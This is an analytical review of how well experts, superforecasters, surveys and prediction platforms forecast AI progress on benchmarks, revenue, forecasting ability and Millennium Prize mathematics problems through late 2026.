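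Steinhardt therefore ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. Judging the others by Metaculus' later forecast favors Metaculus, so its place above the experts is the least secure part of the ranking. The actual results have since confirmed that the experts were closer than the superforecasters.

Some of the experts' lead may have come from following the news. At the initial stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't heard of Minerva. The paper reporting its 50.3% score came out around the time those forecasts were due, and the AI experts had probably seen it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a great deal by October. Knowing the latest results helps much more with short-range forecasts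 than with questions about 2050.

The experts' performance surprised Steinhardt, who had thought in 2022 that researchers were even worse than forecasters at predicting progress. He had based that view on casual conversations, while the XPT asked for written probabilities and offered some money for accuracy. He concluded that researchers can forecast reasonably well with a little training and the right incentives. People with inside knowledge might do better still, but they may not be free to use it. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did.

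### Metaculus' wider record on AI

Two benchmark questions are too few to judge a platform with thousands, and Metaculus' broader record on AI is less impressive. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 111 questions about AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. On questions that asked for a number or a date, Metaculus only narrowly beat chance and did worse than it usually does across the site, even though there were prizes. Overall, it predicted progress neither too fast nor too slow. The same questions also ran on Hypermind, which would have allowed a much larger comparison than Steinhardt's, but the analysis scored only Metaculus.

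A smaller group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had done better on an earlier set of questions, which they answered on a separate part of the site in late 2019 and early 2020. Their average logarithmic score on numerical questions was 1.766, compared with 0.701 in the later open tournament, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Since the questions were different and only 11 numerical ones had resolved, the smaller group may just have had easier questions.

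Metaculus' own analysis of its AI questions is more favorable. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* gives the community prediction a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, about 17% less error than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On numerical questions, scored with a similar measure for whole probability curves, the community prediction had about 44% less error than a baseline forecast. A second Metaculus aggregate, which gave more weight to users with good records, did better on yes-or-no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on numerical ones.

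AI also seems harder for Metaculus users to forecast than other subjects. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or users may have known less about AI than about politics.

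### ESPAI's 2016 milestones

ESPAI asked researchers for the dates of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay, rather than for benchmark scores, so its record can't be ranked with those of Metaculus and the XPT. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers in February 2023. The survey defined a milestone as feasible if a leading lab could reach it within a year of deciding to, so Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and allowed labs one more year to reach each milestone.

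Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that 10 had happened. The overall Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29), so the researchers' general sense of pace in 2016 was about right.

The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as they did. Levermore rounded their probabilities to the nearest figure they had given, which probably worsened their score by 5–10%. Without the rounding, they would have scored about 0.19 or 0.20, still only a little better than the flat 30%. They expected too much progress in games and robotics, and too little in writing and programming. For example, their median date for simple Python programs,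 such as one that sorts a list, was 2026, but AI could write them in 2021.

Alexander graded the same milestones with help from judges, comparing each outcome with the researchers' median date. By his count, the researchers were too early on six and too late on six. His main example of their accuracy is the high school history essay. They expected AI to achieve this in 2023, and he considers it to have done so that year.

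However, counting early and late arrivals in 2023 can mislead, because a milestone with a median date of 2026 could only be early or still pending, while one with a median date of 2020 could already be late. Levermore's method avoids this by using the probability the researchers had given each milestone of being reached by the scoring date.

### The 2022 survey went badly

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions between June and August that year, a few months before ChatGPT came out. By Alexander's count, nine of the 32 milestones had happened by 2023, all before the new sample's median dates. Eight happened before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening.

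AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the survey went out. It had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. The median date for writing simple Python programs was 2025, although AI had been writing them since 2021. Respondents may have assumed that the survey covered only future achievements, and so interpreted these milestones as something harder.

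That doesn't explain the milestones ChatGPT reached. The judges credited it with five that no AI had reached by the time of the survey, including answering factual questions better than an expert. The median researcher had expected them to take between four and ten years, but they took about three months.

The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander scored them and called the results exceptionally poor. The 10% dates are a better test. If the researchers had been well calibrated, about one milestone in ten would come before its 10% date. Leaving out the three that had already happened, that would be at most about three of the remaining 29, but at least five came that early. Most of these came from a single product, so they are closer to one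 large error than to five independent ones.

Researchers also did poorly at predicting the order in which milestones would arrive. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. The milestone they expected first, beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*, hadn't happened when he wrote.

The 2022 sample did worse than the 2016 one, and Alexander suspects this is because many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever year they are asked. Those answers happened to fit the pace of progress after 2016 but were far too long in 2022. The two samples were also mostly different people, since only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had answered before.

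Effort may also matter. ESPAI's respondents and the XPT's AI experts made their forecasts during the same summer and autumn, but the XPT experts had months to read, argue and revise, while ESPAI's respondents answered many questions in one sitting. The XPT experts did reasonably well on benchmarks. However, benchmark forecasters can extrapolate from past scores, and there were no such scores for history essays, so the difference in questions may explain the results just as well.

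Few of the dates forecast in the 2023 survey have passed. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents can now do both. This is slight evidence in favor of the researchers' forecasts, but many more milestones would be needed to show whether the pace they expected was right or still too slow.

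### How much depends on the judge

Levermore judged that 10 of the 2016 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, thought that AI could already translate as well as a bilingual person but doubted that it could transcribe speech as well as the best human transcribers. Levermore had marked the first as false and the second as true.

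A single ruling can change the score noticeably. Levermore's method gave translation a 10% chance, so the squared error is 0.01 if the milestone wasn't met and 0.81 if it was. Because the Brier score is an average over 32 milestones, changing that verdict to "met" adds 0.025, more than half the gap between the researchers' 0.21 and the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Transcription also had a 10% chance, so reversing both verdicts, as the reader would, leaves the total unchanged. If the changes didn't cancel out, two or three disputed rulings could make the 2016 researchers look either skilled or no better than always answering 50%.

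Alexander's tables show the same difficulty. The table for the 2016 survey counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but the table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. Counting them as achieved would have raised the 2022 table's total of milestones that arrived early from nine to eleven.

Judges can't be sure whether a milestone was "feasible" if no lab publicly reached it. In 2019, DeepMind's AI AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human *StarCraft II* players, but not the best. Another year of work might have been enough to beat them too, in which case the milestone was feasible even if nobody did the work. Levermore counted only what labs had publicly achieved, which probably makes the researchers look too optimistic about games, where labs had less reason to continue. This is less of a problem for language tasks, because companies had strong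 reasons to release the best systems they could build.

Some judgments from 2023 are also out of date. For example, AI has since proved publishable new theorems, which the 2016 sample expected around 2066 and the 2022 sample around 2037. If the forecasts were scored again now, both samples would appear to have underestimated progress in mathematics more than they did in the original scorings.

### Benchmarks that have run out

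MATH and MMLU are now too easy to be useful tests of the leading models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, already close to the benchmark's estimate of 89.8% for experts in each subject, and the best models have since passed 90% on both tests. The olympiad question has also resolved.

Scores on these benchmarks are already near their maximum, so forecasters can't underestimate them by much, and we would learn little from later forecasts about who underestimates AI. Language models were also improving unusually fast from a low starting point in 2022 and 2023, which favored the most optimistic forecasters. To find out whether Metaculus users and AI experts were better forecasters or just more optimistic, we need harder questions, including some on which progress turned out to be slow.

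## Who was closer on the questions asked since late 2024?

More recent questions cover harder benchmarks than MATH and MMLU, as well as revenue, use at work and other things that needn't follow test scores. In a survey about 2025, a self-selected group who expected AI to advance quickly came close on most benchmarks, but forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies reached. Forecasts by LEAP's experts and superforecasters have so far been too low on most of the questions that can be checked. The survey's respondents and LEAP's panelists mostly answered different questions, so their errors don't show which group forecast better.

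### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people in the winter of 2024–25 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey was a one-off questionnaire like ESPAI, but anyone could answer it, as on a crowd platform. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks between 30 November and 20 January, and received usable answers from 421 people (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

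Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than ESPAI's forecast of 2047. Wording may explain part of the difference, because AI Digest asked about "every cognitive task" and ESPAI's definition also covers physical tasks. Three quarters of respondents gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes.

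Four of the survey's benchmarks test practical computer skills:

- **RE-Bench** consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution.
- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real problems from Python software projects.
- **Cybench** consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- **OSWorld** consists of several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

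| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Level respondents started from | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

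The median was also almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But some of the outcomes are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score is Gemini 3 Pro's result on only five of the seven problems, and other recent models might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score isn't for quite the same test people had forecast.

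The organizers unintentionally made Cybench harder to forecast by telling respondents that the best score was 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Adding the same 27 points to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, still 10 points too low. Some respondents also expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected models to reach the benchmark's practical ceiling of about 90%, as models had on other tests once scores began to climb steeply.

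Respondents could also enter a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the answer. That is good calibration overall, and much better than Hypermind's forecasters managed on MATH and MMLU in 2022. The share varied widely by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. Only about a third of respondents entered valid ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

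### Why did they miss the revenue?

The question was about annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Someone who forecast the total for 2025 instead would have given a number that was too low, since revenue was rising all year. Epoch AI doubts that many people did this. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year, though the other 22 were vague.

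An outdated starting point probably mattered more. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the companies' total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than $11 billion short.

The organizers had also told respondents that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which implied a higher annualized figure by December. The median forecast of $16 billion for all three companies was not much higher than this projection for OpenAI alone. Even Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, forecast only about $17 billion. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, contrary to the common belief that people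 overestimate how useful AI will be.

### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rated its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey asked whether those ratings would rise in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would reach medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats would reach high. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

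OpenAI also changed how it tracks CBRN threats, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. If that is right, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Without the CBRN question, the score is 0.14, which is good.

Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But a model could also earn the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility. The answers to these questions also depend on how one company rates its own products.

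### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time.

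People who expected HLMI early tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. The groups' views also overlapped more than you might expect from their labels, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040 and the later group therefore contained few people who thought it was many decades away.

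Someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is distant, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. One year of benchmark scores can't settle such a disagreement.

People who forecast very early dates could still do well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of its staff in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern about technology, and worst on the two coding benchmarks, where they expected too much progress. The list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names, so it may overstate how well the group did.

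### Metaculus had the same questions but few forecasters

Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* copied AI Digest's questions, so it is the closest thing to a direct comparison for 2025. Very few people took part. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* had five forecasters at its first known reading, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had eight, and *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had seven.

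| Quantity | AI Digest median | Metaculus, early | Metaculus, during 2025 | Metaculus, last known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 79.8% | 90.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 73.9% | 82.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | — | 72% | — | 72.6% |
| Lab revenue | $16 billion | $15.7 billion | $20.6 billion | $29.8 billion | $30.4 billion |

The early Metaculus forecasts were closer than AI Digest's on both benchmarks and about as close on revenue. But with so few people, one or two well-informed users could have produced that result. The exact dates of the readings are also unknown, so the Metaculus users may have had newer information.

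The last readings are very accurate, but much of the answer was probably public by then. They show the benefit of updating a forecast, which AI Digest's respondents couldn't do after January. Updating didn't always help. The SWE-bench forecast apparently rose from about 80% to 90% before falling back towards the right answer. On RE-Bench, Metaculus users gave 1.22 at one point, but the median of 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) was 0.93, further from the outcome of 1.13.

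Results also depended on which Metaculus users answered. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran its own copies of two questions, which closed on 17 February 2025. Its ten forecasters gave a median of 94.2% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). This was more than 13 points too high and less accurate than the forecasts from AI Digest's respondents or the site's other users. On revenue, nine students gave $18.2 billion, which was slightly more accurate than AI Digest's median.

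### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most LEAP questions concern dates that haven't arrived, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
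| Work that AI assists, end of 2025 | About 4% for most panelists | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. METR published the new figure, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, three days before the survey closed, so panelists who had already answered could not use it.

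The record can't fall, so the experts' forecast will be too high only if the record rises by less than 10% in the rest of the year. That is unlikely, since a single update doubled it. In October, Todd considered a personal forecast of six hours on track. Superforecasters were slightly closer than experts, but a six-minute difference means little.

No platform has a close equivalent to this question. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has the same deadline, and traders gave roughly even odds to a horizon above 20 hours. But that market is about the length of tasks AI completes only half the time, which are much longer than those it completes more reliably, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly.

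LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI models on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores are more than double the forecast for 2026.

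A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. If the problems were independent, a model with a 14% chance on each would solve five or more about one time in twenty. When many models take the test, one could score high partly by luck. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best score, but the miss is weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability than it appears from the percentages.

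Panelists made a smaller error in forecasting AI's use at work, according to Todd's figures. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. This is one of the fairer tests because the deadline had passed and the result could have been above or below the forecast.

The revenue total depends on how each company counts sales. When customers buy AI models through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its own share and Anthropic records the full price, according to Epoch AI. Counting Anthropic's sales the way OpenAI does would lower the $100 billion total, perhaps enough to put it below the superforecasters' $90 billion in July. But revenue has been growing so quickly that this would probably only delay when it passed their forecast.

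### How close was AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about AI companies automating their own research and building superintelligence by the end of 2027. It describes the single path its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, because superintelligence could be delayed for many years but couldn't arrive much sooner than in the story.

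*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 story. At that rate, a year of events in the story takes about 18 months.

The 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. They first averaged within categories, such as compute and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would have dominated a direct average.

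Individual predictions varied much more:

- **Coding benchmarks:** The story had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the story's $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
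- **Time horizons:** Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally published, which contained an error.

The authors also judged that most of the story's descriptions of events were on schedule, though grading loosely worded descriptions takes a lot of judgment. Competition between companies was one clear exception. In the story, the leader was three to nine months ahead, but the authors thought the real gap was two months at most.

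By October 2026, Todd put the actual overall pace at 70–90% of the story's and called the story one of the most accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion that month.

AI Digest's respondents also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score and underestimated revenue. Their error on revenue was much larger. The two sets of forecasts aren't fully independent, since Lifland helped write the story and organize the survey.

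### How far can Todd's ranking be trusted?

Todd ranks company leaders first, AI experts second, and superforecasters and the public last. Todd also suggests that someone would have done well by taking the leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowing six to 18 months for them to come true.

Todd made five forecasts for LEAP that could be checked by October. Three were within the stated range, and two were far too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

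Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a similar improvement later might take it from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who add two points each time will fall further behind.

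The selection of questions makes the general finding of underestimation look stronger than it is. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proved too low but not yet too high. The LEAP questions on time horizons and revenue have this problem. AI Digest's survey avoids it by checking every answer against the same past deadline, and its median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Todd also points out that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

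Selection can't explain all of the errors. LiveCodeBench Pro scores were more than double the experts' forecast a year before the date they were forecasting for, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. Forecasters probably erred more often by being too cautious, at least on technical progress and revenue.

The order of the groups is less certain. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers, and that when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. This supports Todd's order. But superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts on time horizons, and with groups this close, a different choice of questions could reverse the order.

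Hindsight is a bigger problem when grading company leaders' predictions than when grading panelists'. Panelists gave numbers for set dates, while leaders often make broad public predictions without a probability or resolution criteria. A grader has to decide which statements count and what would fulfill them after learning what happened. Todd's rule of six to 18 months also allows a threefold range. The rule would be more convincing if someone applied it to new statements before learning the results.

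### When will AI forecast as well as superforecasters?

On one LEAP question, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did. The question was about ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' set by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

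The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" in a short February 2026 summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary left out what the superforecasters thought the result would mean. Some had given an early date because they thought the benchmark favored AI. Many of its questions concern weather, sports or financial data, which AI can look up and analyze quickly. The institute also tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually win by chance.

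The criticism of the summary was fair, but it doesn't change the forecasts. The panelists had to predict when AI would pass a particular test, and a person can expect that to happen soon without thinking it very important. The institute's full report did include their doubts.

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

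LEAP's question remains open because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two are equal, and the question requires beating the baseline, not just matching it. But parity in mid-2026 makes the superforecasters' 2028 forecast look much more accurate than the later dates, and even 2028 may be too late.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed that AI had caught up with superforecasters in any wider sense. The 2024 forecasts came mostly from people working alone who rarely updated, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute acknowledges that comparisons with this old baseline become less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but these objections hold regardless of who makes them.

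AI systems may also score well by copying the crowd. ForecastBench takes some questions from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket and gives systems the current crowd forecast or market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) checked the benchmark's results in August and found that no entrant had reliably beaten those prices after allowing for the number of entrants. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, parity between AI systems and superforecasters may mean only that both did about as well as the market.

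Metaculus runs a test that avoids the frozen baseline by having its Pro Forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a lead of only 1.25 points for spring 2026 and 0.26 for the summer, too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment cited the test in July as evidence that people still led by a large margin, a claim that matches only the 2025 result.

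The summer result compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind, and four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. De Neufville had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), considers it close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the new view is consistent with Metaculus' results.

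## What did each source expect of AI in mathematics?

Metaculus users, the researchers ESPAI surveyed and LEAP's panelists all forecast when AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI helped solve two such problems between September and November 2026, many years before the median date in either ESPAI or LEAP. Forecasts about contests and benchmarks were generally more accurate, but most of them also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

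### The olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, high school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. Less than three years before July 2025, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by that date, and its domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute counted gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as enough to resolve the question. A rule requiring an official medal might have left it open, since the contest is for school students. Wording mattered much more on the later, harder questions.

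### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might need several days to solve, with answers that a computer can check. These are the main forecasts:

| Who | When they answered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, as a LEAP panelist | From Aug 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by Sept 2026 |
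| LEAP experts | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by Sept 2026 |
| LEAP public | 2025 | 50% by 2030 | 94% by Sept 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents' accuracy was probably partly luck. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% while people were still answering. Epoch AI notes that the organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey's release. Some respondents were therefore predicting a twentyfold rise and others less than a doubling, and the median of 40% combines their forecasts.

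LEAP's panelists answered later in 2025 and expected lower scores. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of theirs, so the typical panelist expected a lower score for that date than AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025. AI passed 32% before 2026 began. Still, 23% of LEAP's experts expected a score of at least 90% for 2030, a level that Murphy and colleagues call saturation and that AI reached more than three years early.

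The experts' forecast for 2030 would have been too low even if progress had continued at its 2025 pace. o3 scored 24%, solving about one problem for every three it failed. By the end of 2025, AI solved about two for every three it failed, so the ratio had roughly doubled in a year. At that rate, the score would have been about 55% in September 2026 and reached 75% in late 2027. The actual score in September 2026 was about 94%. Measured from o3's score, progress seems to have sped up a great deal in 2026, but most of that acceleration disappears when measured from the 2% that models scored before o3, because progress in 2025 was then already very fast.

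### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the forecasters in this table answered:

| Source | Asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | Dec 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
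| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists in solving it | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | About Nov 2024 | Anyone, human or AI, solves the next one | Median Oct 2031 |
| Metaculus | About Nov 2024 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median Oct 2039 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Same as the previous row | Median Dec 2035 |

If the chance the LEAP experts gave rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in about 2038, 16 years before the ESPAI researchers' date. But the LEAP experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of more than 81% by 2040 and another quarter giving less than 30%.

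Respondents answered after the olympiad result. Those who gave high chances cited the gold medals and progress on FrontierMath. Those who gave low chances thought the Millennium problems were a different kind of challenge. One mathematician wrote that gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while someone can spend a career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Another expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the Millennium problems.

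By June 2026, only 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030 and a 7.3% chance that it wouldn't happen by January 2070. In another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether AI would do so before July 2025. The median forecast from 73 people was 1%, and AI didn't solve one by then.

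In about November 2024, Metaculus users also gave a 40% chance that AI would be the one to solve the next Millennium problem. Combined with even odds that somebody would solve one by October 2031, this implies about a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that AI would solve one by then, assuming the date and the solver are unrelated. LEAP's experts gave nearly the same answer a year later.

### What AI proved between September and November 2026

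The first of the remaining six problems was solved on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time even though its total energy stays finite.

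The Clay Mathematics Institute states the problem in four versions, and the proof establishes the two in which the flow breaks down. A group of copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, with up to about 10,000 running at once, found the argument 88 hours after the first copies started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

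On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 papers. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects some practical uses to follow once people understand the ideas. The results astonished mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that one result, known as "Quasi-Riemann", had seemed like "complete science fiction".

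Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, a Millennium problem about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times, confirmed with two separate tools that it proved the standard statement, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

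Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that day. AI had therefore helped solve two of the six remaining Millennium problems in less than eleven weeks.

### How much does "independently" rule out?

LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one, and both proofs clearly meet that standard. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) similarly describes the year's main results as resolved "with substantial help from AI systems".

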